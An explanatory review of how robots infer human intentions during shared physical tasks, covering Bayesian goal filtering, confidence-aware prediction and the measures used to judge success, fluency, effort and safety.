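# Do human intention models make physical human-robot collaboration more reliable, and how is the gain measured?

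## What is a human intention model, and what does a robot do with it?

In physical human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot do a physical task together, in a shared space or on a shared object. A human intention model is the part of the robot's software that estimates what the person is about to do or wants done, and how certain that estimate is. The robot can use the estimate to start fetching a tool before anyone asks for it, or to start turning a heavy box they are carrying together as the person heads into a corner.

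One of the two forms of collaboration is the side-by-side task, in which a person and a robot share a workspace and may hand things over but do not move an object together. In *Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration* (Hernandez-Cruz, Zhang and Youcef-Toumi, 2024), for example, a person and a robot arm gather cereal, milk and a banana for one bowl. When the person reaches for the milk, the robot removes the milk from its own list of steps. It also places a virtual obstacle between the person's wrist and the jug, so that its arm steers around the reach before the reach is complete.

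In joint carrying, a person and a robot hold and move the same object, as two people do with a sofa. In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026), a person and a wheeled robot with an arm carried a storage box around a series of tight turns. If the robot guesses the person's intention wrongly while they share a box, the person feels the mistake in their hands at once, whereas when the two work side by side, the robot may turn up in the wrong place with the wrong tool.

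### What "intention" stands for

*Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023), a review of the field, calls the notion of intention "complicated and ill defined". The intentions it describes range from high-level to low-level: an overall strategy (take equal turns), the next action (attach the red leg to the table), a place (put the tool in the top-left corner) and the path of a hand.

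Intention models for joint carrying tend to be low-level. Yang and Mavrogiannis's model uses the last three seconds of the box's motion and a planned route, with no list of goals, to forecast how the box will move and rotate over the next second. Other systems forecast the force the person will apply. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, also model the kind of help the person wants, meaning whether they are busy on their own or reaching for the robot's arm to guide it by hand.

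A robot that "understands human intentions" has usually picked one of five spots on a table as the person's target, or predicted how a box will move over the next second. This is a narrower sense of intention than the one used in philosophy or everyday life.

### Where the idea came from

The review credits an early paper co-written by its own first author, *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007). In the paper's simulated factory, a person brought cart parts to a workbench and a robot fetched the tool to join them. A purely reactive robot stays at the bench until it can see which tool the parts need. The anticipatory robot counted how often each state of the bench had led to each tool and converted the counts into probabilities. It then compared the expected time for fetching a tool, returning one, swapping one for another, or waiting,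 and chose the option with the lowest expected time.

When a simulated partner always moved on to the cart's body after its floor, waiting was the robot's better choice for four rounds. From the fifth, it left early for the welder. When the partner followed this order only 70 percent of the time, waiting remained the better choice for twelve rounds. For one distant wrench, the robot never left early, even after 31 perfectly consistent rounds, because the penalty for a wasted trip was too high. The 2007 design thus already separated how likely a prediction is from whether it is worth acting on.

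Hoffman and Breazeal then tested the two robots with 27 people, each of whom built ten carts with one of the robots. People's best times were significantly shorter with the anticipatory robot. Their average times were also shorter, but that difference was not significant at the usual 95 percent level. The difference in people's opinions was clearer. They rated the anticipatory robot's contribution to the fluency of the work (how well the two partners' actions mesh in time) at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the reactive robot.

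Hoffman and Breazeal's follow-up, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, moved to a physical robot and found that the version with anticipation was significantly more efficient and fluent than a comparable system without it. Oddly, people who worked with the anticipatory robot also blamed themselves more. The founding evidence is about speed and people's opinions, not whether teams complete more of their tasks.

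### What the robot senses

One participant in the 2007 study complained that "the robot should watch what I'm grabbing in advance". The robot couldn't do this because it perceived only the workbench, and only while standing at it. Later systems observe the person directly. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) reviews what each signal from the person is useful for.

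Body and hand motion, usually tracked by cameras, gives early warning of a reach, but the same movement can serve different goals, and at close quarters bodies block the view. Contact force is the clearest sign of what someone wants right now, but a robot that relies on it alone can't help until the person has already pushed. Gaze and muscle activity can come before any visible movement, though the sensors need calibration for each user and some people find them intrusive. Speech is the most direct channel when people use it, but much of the time they just hold out a hand. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2025 review, treats spoken language as a source of the speaker's goals and unstated assumptions.

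Combining signals can make predictions much more accurate. In the breakfast task, Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues identified the target object with 43 percent accuracy from head orientation alone and 48 percent from hand orientation alone. Hand velocity alone gave 31 percent, about the same as guessing among three objects. All three signals together gave 90 percent. The test set had only ten recorded reaches, and the scores measure only object identification, with no robot involved.

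### From a belief to a movement

Huang and colleagues, who compared their system with simpler robots in a user study, describe each step from sensing to robot motion. A person lines up the halves of electrical connectors at four places on a table, in any order, and a robot arm presses each pair together. Cameras track the person's right wrist thirty times a second. From the wrist's path, the software maintains a belief, meaning a probability for each place the person might be heading to. If the probability for one of the four connector places stays above 0.8 for two seconds, the robot adds that connector to its queue to press. The two-second wait is meant to screen out a hand that is only passing over.

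Pressing sometimes fails, and the person then has to guide the arm to the right spot. The robot uses the same belief to detect when the person is reaching for the arm. Once the probability of that reach stays above 0.9 for half a second, the arm stops avoiding the hand and approaches it. If the hand turns out to be going to a connector, the arm returns to its own work. The person can guide the arm only when the contact force exceeds 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms.

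Where to set such thresholds depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *HOI4ABOT* (2023), a robot bartender grasps the bottle when it predicts that the person will approach the cup. The robot can undo this step, and lets go if the person moves away. It pours only after detecting the cup in the person's hand.

An intention model normally runs on top of compliant control, which lets the robot yield to the forces a person applies. Cardona and colleagues describe one version, impedance control, as a virtual spring and damper between the robot's movement and the outside force. Research in this area usually uses admittance control, in which the robot measures a push and computes a motion in response, as if its hand were a light object in thick fluid. With Yang and Mavrogiannis's settings, a steady net push of 10 newtons moves the robot's hand at 0.4 metres per second, and this motion fades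 when the push ends. Their controller adds this velocity to the predicted one, so a person who disagrees with the prediction can push against it. The compliant layer responds 500 times a second, while the prediction changes only 20 times a second.

The safety functions, the parts of a machine whose failure could directly raise the risk of injury, sit lower still. ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, lists the protective stop among them (ISO, 2025). Safeguarding equipment triggers a protective stop, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop. The standard also covers limits on power and force, and monitoring of the robot's speed and its distance from people. None of these functions requires the robot to infer a person's intention.

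Laboratory prototypes often use simpler safety measures. Huang and colleagues ran their arm at 30 percent of its top speed and steered it away from the tracked wrist. That is sensible, but the collision avoidance depends on the same wrist tracker as the intention model, so a tracking error can cause errors in both. For the carrying trials, Yang and Mavrogiannis had an experimenter stand by with a wireless emergency stop.

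### How the belief changes

The belief usually comes from a Bayesian filter, a procedure that revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Huang and colleagues start with a single-layer version, which has one list of goals, then stack several layers. Each round of filtering has two steps.

The first is a prediction. People change their minds, so before looking at new data the filter moves some probability away from the current favourite. A number κ (kappa) gives the chance that the person still has the same goal as a moment ago, and the remaining 1 − κ is split evenly among the other goals. With two goals, A and B, and a current belief b in A:

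predicted belief in A = κ × b + (1 − κ) × (1 − b)

In the second step, the update, the filter computes a likelihood for each goal, which is how probable the latest observation would be if that were the person's goal. In the connector task, the likelihood comes from a simple model in which the wrist moves toward the goal at its recent speed, plus noise. The filter multiplies each predicted belief by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

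Suppose κ is 0.9, the robot starts with no idea, and every observation is three times as probable under A as under B.

| Round | Belief in A at the start | After prediction | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

In the second round, prediction gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The update then multiplies 0.70 by 3 and 0.30 by 1, so the new belief is 2.1 / (2.1 + 0.3) = 0.875. If the same evidence keeps arriving, the belief levels off just under 0.95, because the filter always allows for the person changing their mind.

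That leftover doubt helps the robot adjust when the person changes goal. If the person heads for A for ten rounds and then turns to B, so that the evidence now favours B three to one, the belief in A falls to 0.67 after one round and 0.37 after two, by which point the robot has caught up. With κ set to 1, ten contrary rounds would only bring the belief back to even. Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues use this second kind of filter, which starts each round from the previous round's result without moving any belief to the alternatives. It may be adequate for a single short reach, but it looks like the wrong choice for a long job with many changes of goal.

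The implied chance that the person switches goals within any given second depends on both κ and the update rate. Huang and colleagues set κ to 0.99, which at thirty updates a second implies roughly a one-in-four chance.

A belief of 0.92 is also only as accurate as the likelihoods used to compute it. Huang and colleagues had to loosen their first method of computing the likelihoods because it made the belief swing too sharply. The probabilities add up to one over the listed goals, so when a person reaches for their phone, the model still assigns them a connector as their goal.

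### Networks with no stated intention

All the methods so far produce an explicit estimate of the person's intention, which a programmer can print out, compare with what the person did, and put a threshold on. A neural network can do without one. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, on demonstrations of people working together with a teleoperated robot. Its mathematics includes the person's intention as a hidden variable, and the right movement is an average over everything the person might want, weighted by how probable each possibility is given the camera images. This describes what a good network would have to achieve, but no part of the network outputs those probabilities. Joint carrying is seeing a similar shift, and *COACT* (2026) trains a single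 policy to lift, carry and place an object with a person, without hand-crafted subtasks.

Hoffman and colleagues describe a trade-off between Bayesian methods, which are easy to interpret but depend heavily on the designer's assumptions, and neural networks, which assume less but are difficult to inspect and need more data, which is hard to collect from people. Yang and Mavrogiannis's carrying model falls somewhere in between because it is a neural network whose output is a forecast that anyone can check against where the box went. An experimenter can switch off a separate intention model and see how the team performs without it, but a single network may have no separate intention model to switch off.

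### Success, reliability and safety

The success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own definition of a completed task. Yang and Mavrogiannis count a carry as successful if the box reaches the goal without a collision or a lost grip. By that definition, a carry in which the person dragged the robot around every corner counts the same as an effortless one.

Reliability is how consistently the team completes the task across people, trials and conditions. Suppose two robots each help ten people carry a box, ten times per person. The first robot drops the box once with each person. The second drops it every time with one person and never with the other nine. Both succeed in 90 percent of trials, but the second is less reliable because its success depends on who it is working with.

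Safety means a low enough chance of harm to people, and a robot can complete its task without being safe. It can deliver a box on time after its arm has passed a centimetre from someone's face. Conversely, a protective stop that halts the arm short of someone's hand may well be recorded as a failed trial. Safety also cannot be judged from the intention model or the robot alone. ISO (2025) dropped the term "collaborative robot" from ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations, on the grounds that only a whole application, including its workpieces and task program, can be validated as collaborative.

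## When can a prediction prevent a failure, and when can it cause one?

An intention model affects a joint task only by changing what the robot does, most simply by letting it start earlier. In the tabletop task of *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022), one version of the robot begins its reach as soon as the person's hand starts to withdraw. This version tracks which movement the person is making without predicting anything, yet it did substantially better than a person or a robot working alone. A prediction lets the robot start before the hand withdraws, so it can save at most the time between that earlier start and the withdrawal.

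A forecast can also shorten the robot's path during a handover, because the arm can head for the meeting point instead of following the person's hand across the workspace. In *ManiCast*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2023) replayed ten recorded handovers to a real robot arm. With their forecast, the arm travelled 404 millimetres to the meeting point instead of 459, and took 4.0 seconds instead of 4.6. In a table-setting task, the arm nearly hit the person when it responded only to their current position, but with the forecast it slowed down in time to stay out of their way.

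Knowing the person's goal lets the robot fetch the right part, as in Hoffman and Breazeal's cart factory. When both partners hold the same object, it also keeps the robot from pulling the wrong way. People who move an object together can use small back-and-forth forces to agree on where it should go. *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent* (Rysbek, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that detects these forces and varies how firmly it keeps to its own destination, so that it can give way.

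Each benefit has a matching failure when the prediction is wrong. The arm can head for the wrong meeting point, block the spot the person is about to reach into, or hand something over before the person is ready. A correct prediction can also go out of date. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot helping a mason lay bricks when rain drives the crew indoors to hang drywall. The water and buckets it has brought are still useful, but any more mortar gets in the way. They point out that most earlier methods assume the person's goal stays fixed.

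### When acting early pays

Suppose that acting early saves b seconds if the guess is right and costs c seconds if it is wrong, compared with waiting until the person's intention is obvious. If the guess is right with probability p, the average saving is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the robot should act early when

p > c / (b + c)

If a correct guess saves 4 seconds and a wrong one loses 12, the threshold is 12/16, or 0.75. If the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 0.5. By this rule, the threshold of 0.8 that Huang and colleagues used is right if a mistake loses four times as much time as a correct guess saves, and their threshold of 0.9 is right if it loses nine times as much.

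The rule works only if the stated probabilities match how often the predictions are right. At a stated probability of 0.8, the robot in the example should save an average of 0.8 seconds each time it acts early. If its predictions are right only 70% of the time, it loses an average of 0.8 seconds instead.

If a wrong move causes twenty minutes of rework, the threshold rises to 0.997, and a developer would have to check many hundreds of predictions to tell 0.997 from 0.99. Injuries can't sensibly be measured in lost seconds, which is a good reason to leave preventing them to safety functions that don't depend on the prediction.

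Another option is to make mistakes less serious. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot favours actions that help with many of the recipes the person might be making, such as chopping vegetables that could go into a salad or a stew. This also leaves the person to do the more specific steps, which reveal the recipe. Mistakes are also less serious when the person can step in. One of Huang and colleagues' participants liked that "there was an option for me to intervene and fix the failure".

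### Better on average, worse at the edges

Following the rule can make a robot less reliable even if its probabilities are well calibrated. For example, a team might do 100 rounds of a task with the same penalties as before. The robot guesses correctly 90 percent of the time, and a round succeeds if the team finishes within 30 seconds.

| | Robot that waits | Robot that acts early |
|---|---|---|
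| Time when the guess is right (90 rounds) | 20 s | 16 s |
| Time when the guess is wrong (10 rounds) | 20 s | 32 s |
| Average time | 20 s | 17.6 s |
| Success rate | 100% | 90% |

The early robot is 12 percent faster on average but fails in ten rounds that the waiting robot would have completed. With a 35-second limit, the early robot would have had no failures. The experimenter's choice of time limit can therefore affect whether a faster robot is also more successful.

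*ManiCast* reports a real example in one of the simpler forecasts it tested, which assumed that the person's hand would keep its current speed and direction. When a robot stirring a pot had to make way for a person adding vegetables, this forecast stopped the arm 368 milliseconds earlier than tracking the hand's current position did, and the *ManiCast* forecast stopped it 247 milliseconds earlier. But the simple forecast had a false-detection rate of 67 percent, against zero for the *ManiCast* forecast. In the handovers, the simple forecast found the right meeting point in two cases out of ten, and the *ManiCast* forecast found it in all ten. The simple forecast still had the shortest average time to the meeting point, 3.8 seconds, because Kedia and colleagues averaged only over handovers in which the forecast had the right goal. These are small tests (the stirring task had nine reaches),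 but the gap in errors is large.

Average forecasting error can mislead in a similar way. Most of a stirring recording is easy to predict, but the moment that matters is when a hand comes in. The version of the model trained for accuracy across the whole recording had lower overall error than the version trained with extra weight on those moments. However, it identified the handover point only 189 milliseconds sooner than hand tracking did, while the weighted version identified it 450 milliseconds sooner.

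### Confidence-aware prediction

A threshold doesn't help much when the person is doing something the model has no place for. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, worked on this problem with a small drone flying around a walking person. They start from the Boltzmann model of human choice, in which people usually, but not always, take the action that best serves their goal. Each action u has a score Q(u), which is higher the more directly the action leads to the goal. The probability of an action is

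P(u) = exp(β × Q(u)) / (the sum of exp(β × Q) over all possible actions)

The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. Suppose walking straight to the goal scores 0, veering off scores −1 and turning away scores −2.

| β | Straight on | Veering off | Turning away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits, whereas researchers usually interpret it as how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but their path looks irrational under a model that doesn't include the spill. Their robot therefore keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β and updates it at every step, using the same kind of Bayesian filter that other systems use for goals.

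If β can only be 0 or 3, a robot that assigns 90 percent probability to β = 3 predicts that the person will walk straight on with probability 0.89. If the person then turns away, which is about 140 times as probable under β = 0 as under β = 3, the probability of β = 3 drops to 6 percent. The probability of walking straight on drops to 0.37, and the forecast spreads almost evenly over all three directions. The drone's planner rejects any point where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1 percent, so a wider forecast makes the drone stay farther from the person. The forecast narrows once the person walks as modelled again.

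Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated drone, comparing a version that adapted β with versions that kept it very low or very high. All three did about equally well when the model was complete, but the adaptive drone did better when the model was wrong. When the walkers avoided a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them and also arrived sooner. When they headed for a goal that was missing from the model, the distances were similar and the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. However, a drone has much more room to go around a walking person than a robot arm has around someone working at the same table.

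Wide forecasts can leave a robot little room to move. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran this kind of prediction on a graphics processor, fast enough for a wheeled robot to drive among five people. At first the robot was too cautious because the forecasts filled most of the free floor. They fixed this by assuming that anyone standing still would not move fast, but that assumption fails when someone sets off quickly. They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour.

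### When the situation calls for a prediction

The clearest case for prediction comes from *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Context-Aware Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finean, Petrović and colleagues, 2022). A person walked quickly and straight at a wheeled robot with an arm, and the robot had to get out of the way. Without prediction, it always collided. In the team's earlier tests, the person's path had not led straight at the robot, and the robot had coped well enough without prediction. How well a robot does without an intention model can therefore depend on how the experimenters ask people to walk.

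On the straight path, assuming that the person would keep the same speed and direction worked as well as the full method, which also estimates where the person is going. The simpler prediction failed only when an obstacle made the person walk in a curve.

The benefit of an intention model also depends on how far ahead it predicts. On the team's recorded walks, both forecasts were off by an average of 0.28 metres over 1.6 seconds. Over 8 seconds, the simple forecast was off by 2.75 metres and the full method by 1.54. Removing the estimate of the person's goal raised the full method's error to 2.54 metres, so most of its advantage came from the intention model. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's short forecasts for a carried object, a learned model was likewise barely better than assuming steady motion when predicting where the object would shift, but it was clearly better when predicting how the object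 would turn.

A poor prediction can cause a collision. *AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) simulated a person and a robot who both needed to pass through a narrow doorway. One predictor, the Social Force model, treats people as particles attracted to goals and repelled by obstacles. In one round, it predicted that the person would walk towards the wall and then turn sharply, so the robot tried to go first and the two collided. Over 15 rounds, this predictor led to seven collisions, which the study defines as coming within half a metre.

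*AToM*'s own predictor, which revises its estimates of the person's walking speed and preferred distance, avoided these collisions. In two other simulated scenarios, some of the other predictors produced more direct routes but took the robot closer to people. Ten real participants then walked through a doorway 20 times each with the *AToM* robot, without a collision. The simulated people followed scripts, and the tests again involved walking rather than a shared manipulation task.

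A robot can also do worse when it expects its partner to be too erratic. In *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), ten people played a computer game in which a player and a robot must meet at each broken device and repair it together. Each person played eight rounds with each of three robots, which differed in how erratic a partner they planned for. The success rate was 16 percent with the robot that planned for the least erratic partner, 81 percent with the middle one, and 75 percent with the one that planned for the most erratic partner.

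The first robot expected nearly perfect play. When a player forgot to pick up a spare part and went back for it, the robot got stuck. That result is hard to dismiss, since no player succeeded with this robot more than three times in eight. The drop from 81 to 75 percent is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about five rounds out of 80. You et al. say only that overly erratic models "might be counterproductive" and that confirming this would take more participants. The idea is plausible, since a robot that expects anything has little basis for committing to one plan. But the players pressed keys and did not work physically alongside a robot.

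### People respond to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot. Lu and colleagues found that people often did, and reacting seems hard to avoid when a person and a robot share a shelf or table.

*InteRACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes a chicken-or-egg problem in which the robot's plan depends on what the person will do, and what the person does depends on the robot's plan. When a person and a robot are in front of two objects, a model that ignores the robot may give the person an equal chance of reaching for either, and the robot may then treat neither as safe to reach for. A model that also takes in the robot's plan to pick up the can on the right predicts that the person will take the other object. The *InteRACT* model was trained on recordings of two people working together and then on 217 short episodes with a teleoperated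 robot. In all three human-robot tasks, it predicted people's poses one second ahead more accurately than models that ignored the robot's plan.

The task rules set who should wait for whom, so the robot's plan was bound to be informative. The test also used recordings, so no robot acted on the forecasts. Acting on them could create a new risk, because a robot that predicts the person will wait if it goes first has a reason to go first, and the person may not wait.

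How much the robot's presence affects predictions of a person's movement probably depends on how close the person and robot are. When Finean and colleagues removed the part of their walking model that accounts for people avoiding the robot, the average error over 8 seconds rose by only 5 centimetres. For closer work, Liu, Lin and Cui (2026) argue in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* that treating the robot as another object or part of the scenery isn't enough, because it moves by itself and people adjust to it. Their network predicts the person's and the robot's movements together, and outperformed earlier methods on three datasets, including kitchen and assembly-line work.

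Training data can also leave out situations with more than one person. *HABIT* (2026) trained robots on recordings of one person working with one robot, then tested them on sorting waste with two people. There were two collisions, both when the two people moved at the same time.

People's behaviour also shifts as they get used to a robot. In the *AToM* doorway task, one participant always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but was giving way by the end. A model fitted to either person's first few rounds would have been wrong later.

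People sometimes compensate for the robot's mistakes. In Finean and colleagues' curved-path test, the simple forecast pointed away from where the person was going, and the robot did not move aside in time. This is described as a collision in the paper's main text, but according to the caption, the person had to slow down to avoid one. A study that counted only physical contact would have recorded this as a success.

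## What counts as a gain, and how is it measured?

Researchers have no standard set of measures, so whether a near-miss counts as a success or a collision depends on the study. Cardona and colleagues found that most studies of people working with humanoid robots use measures specific to their own task. These measures often hide trade-offs, and they rarely cover uncommon but severe events or whether the robot did what the person wanted.

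### Success

Yang and Mavrogiannis scored each carry as a success or a failure. Xu and colleagues measured progress, the share of a task's steps that the team finished within a time limit. They counted errors separately, as mistakes if the robot recovered by itself and as failures if it needed a reset.

A system's success rate can depend on how success is defined. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person and a robot each had to place four coloured blocks within three minutes. One of the neural networks, running at one and a half times its normal speed, made 100 percent progress in all ten runs, but averaged 0.5 failures and 0.7 mistakes per run. The published averages and standard deviations are only possible if the failures occurred in three of the runs and the mistakes in six. The success rate is therefore 100 percent if success means full progress, 70 percent if it means no failures,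 and 40 percent if it means no mistakes.

| What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All steps finished in time | 100% |
| All steps finished in time, with no reset | 70% |
| All steps finished in time, with no reset and no mistake | 10% to 40% |

A success rate also treats all failures alike, whether the robot stopped short of the shelf or dropped a vase. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed real test results to 101 people online. Success rates left people feeling better informed to judge the robot than descriptions of failures did. But people also highly valued the descriptions, which researchers publish less often than success rates.

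### Time

Studies start and stop timing at different events. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* times its packing task from the person's first reach until someone has packed the last object and withdrawn. Yang and Mavrogiannis start timing when the box first moves, which leaves out any hesitation before that.

Failed trials are a bigger problem when comparing average completion times. Suppose robot A completes eight of ten tasks in 60 seconds each and fails the other two after 10 seconds, while robot B completes all ten in 55 seconds each. A's average is 50 seconds if failures are included, which makes it look faster than B, but 60 seconds if they are left out, which makes it slower. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) includes unsuccessful trials in its averages and warns that a lower time is therefore not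 enough to show greater efficiency.

Yang and Mavrogiannis leave failed trials out of their averages. This is usually the better choice, but it can make a robot that fails mainly on the hardest trials look better than it is, because its average then covers only the easier ones. Each robot in their study failed at most one of its 36 trials, so the exclusion can hardly have affected the results.

### Fluency

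Two teams can finish in the same time even if one works smoothly and the other keeps stopping and starting. Researchers try to capture this difference by recording when each partner is active. In the invented example below, a person fits two panels and a robot screws them down.

| Seconds | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Fits panel 1 | Idle |
| 5–15 | Fits panel 1 | Fetches screws |
| 15–20 | Fits panel 1 | Idle |
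| 20–23 | Idle | Idle |
| 23–32 | Idle | Screws down panel 1 |
| 32–35 | Picks up panel 2 | Screws down panel 1 |
| 35–48 | Fits panel 2 | Idle |
| 48–50 | Fits panel 2 | Moves towards panel 2 |
| 50–60 | Idle | Screws down panel 2 |

Four measures are in common use. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, added joint idleness, the time when neither partner is doing anything.

| Measure | Result | Share of the minute |
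|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 12 + 10 = 22 s | 37% |
| Robot idle time | 5 + 8 + 13 = 26 s | 43% |
| Simultaneous activity | 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 s | 25% |
| Joint idleness | 3 s | 5% |
| Functional delay | 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 s | −3% |

Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the step that depends on it. It is negative when the second partner starts early. The robot started on panel 1 three seconds after the person had finished with it (+3). The person then reached for panel 2 three seconds before the robot had finished panel 1 (−3), and the robot set off for panel 2 two seconds before the person had fitted it (−2). The total of −2 seconds suggests that the team anticipates well, but it does not show the three seconds in which both partners stood waiting.

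If an intention model had let the robot start on panel 1 at second 20, the job would have taken 57 seconds and human idle time would have fallen to 33 percent. The partners would still have overlapped for 15 seconds, but simultaneous activity would have risen from 25 to 26 percent because the job was shorter. A robot that moved its arm for the whole minute without doing any work would score far better, with no robot idle time and 63 percent simultaneous activity.

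The measures also depend on the task and on the robot's speed. *Grip-that-there* (2021) compared ways of dividing work between a person and a robot, and found more simultaneous activity in the one of two tasks that needed closer coordination. This was unexpected, since closer coordination tends to involve more waiting. One possible reason is that the robot took longer over each action than the person did, which left less opportunity for overlap in the other task.

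Recording these times usually takes human judgement. For *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), two members of the research team went through 452 videos and marked the frames in which people stood idle when they could have moved. On the videos both had marked, they agreed closely (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, markings up to a second apart counted as agreement, and a second is longer than the head start of about half a second that a forecast gave the robot in Kedia and colleagues' handovers.

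### Do the timing measures match people's sense of fluency?

Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019) compared the four common measures with people's opinions. Participants watched videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns in a shared workspace, then rated how fluent the teamwork looked. According to Isaacson and colleagues, the ratings correlated significantly with human idle time but not with robot idle time or simultaneous activity. Functional delay had the strongest correlation.

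People may find teamwork more fluent when the human is idle for longer, although most researchers treat human idle time as something to reduce. According to Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Hoffman's viewers responded this way, and Hoffman speculated that they saw the chance to rest as a benefit.

Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot arm working with a real person. They made five sets of three videos, each varying the timing in a different way, and about 50 people online watched each set and rated eight statements. In 33 of the resulting 40 comparisons, the evidence favoured no difference between the videos.

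The clearest exception was the statement that the team "worked fluently together". Agreement with it rose as simultaneous activity went from 28 to 49 percent of the time. The Bayes factor was 18.5, meaning that the ratings were 18.5 times as probable if the videos made a difference as if they did not. This conflicts with Hoffman's result for simultaneous activity, but joint idleness fell in the same videos and could have caused the rise in agreement instead.

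Cutting human idle time from 86 to 73 percent made viewers see the person as a more important member of the team, but made no difference to the other seven ratings. Weiss and colleagues say this mostly supports earlier findings, but they also report that Hoffman found human idle time mattered.

In both studies, the people giving the ratings only watched. Isaacson and colleagues suggest that an idle robot might bother someone working beside it much more than someone watching a simulation. Until someone tests this, a drop in idle time shows that the timing of the work changed, but researchers have to ask people whether they found the work more fluent.

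### Effort

When a person and a robot carry something together, a sensor in the robot's wrist can record force and torque (twisting force). Yang and Mavrogiannis report the average of each, along with interaction work, the mechanical energy exchanged through the shared object:

interaction work = ∫ |F · v| dt

F is the force at the robot's hand, v is the hand's velocity, and F · v counts only the part of the force that acts along the direction of motion. The full version adds torque multiplied by the speed of rotation. If a person pushes with 10 newtons while the box moves at 0.4 metres per second, the work is 4 joules per second, or 20 joules over five seconds. If they then brake for five seconds with the same force at the same speed, that counts as another 20 joules. Without the absolute value, the push and the braking would cancel, and the total would be zero for ten seconds of effort.

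The formula misses some physical effort. Someone pushing with 50 newtons on a robot stuck in a corner does no work, because nothing moves. Holding up one end of a heavy box while walking on level ground also counts as zero work, although it is tiring. Average force includes the push against the stuck robot, so it is useful to have both figures. Neither directly measures how hard the person's muscles are working, because the sensor sits between the robot and the box.

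Less force is not always better, either. Partners also use small forces to agree on a direction, so a very low force could mean that the person has stopped trying to influence the robot.

### Contact and distance

For side-by-side work, the usual measures are the smallest distance between person and robot, the time they spend closer than a set distance, and the number of collisions. The smallest distance describes only one moment, so it is the same for an arm that sweeps past at 10 centimetres and one that hovers there for five seconds. The time spent too close distinguishes those two cases but does not account for how fast the arm is moving.

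A "collision" may involve no contact. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) counts one whenever the distance falls below a preset threshold, much as *AToM* did with its half-metre limit. Xu and colleagues instead counted bumps against people's hands. Collision counts based on such different definitions are not comparable.

Averages are a poor guide to danger because they can hide brief or rare extremes. *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines safety as the average distance between person and robot over every frame of a trial. An arm that spends 59 seconds a metre from the person and one second at 5 centimetres would average 98 centimetres. Cardona and colleagues recommend measures that focus on the worst cases, such as the average of the highest few percent of contact forces. If 95 contacts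 peak at 10 newtons and five at 100, the overall average is 14.5 newtons, but the average of the highest 5% is 100.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires cover what sensors can't, such as frustration, trust and whether people felt safe. The NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire, measures mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* keeps self-rated performance separate from whether the task succeeded, which is sensible because people can misjudge how well they did.

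Similar-sounding questions can also get different answers. Before their experiment, Huang and colleagues asked their ten participants about robots as collaborators. The participants generally trusted a robot with simple tasks but were significantly less willing to work with one, apparently because they doubted that it could read their intentions. A rise in trust therefore does not show that people want to use the robot.

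*Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the HRI Scale Database's expert review of Hoffman's fluency questionnaire, found that its developer had reported tests of reliability and validity. It found no test of factor structure, which would check whether the questions measure one thing or several. Weiss and colleagues' results suggest they measure several, since the rating of team fluency changed in some sets of videos while the other seven ratings did not.

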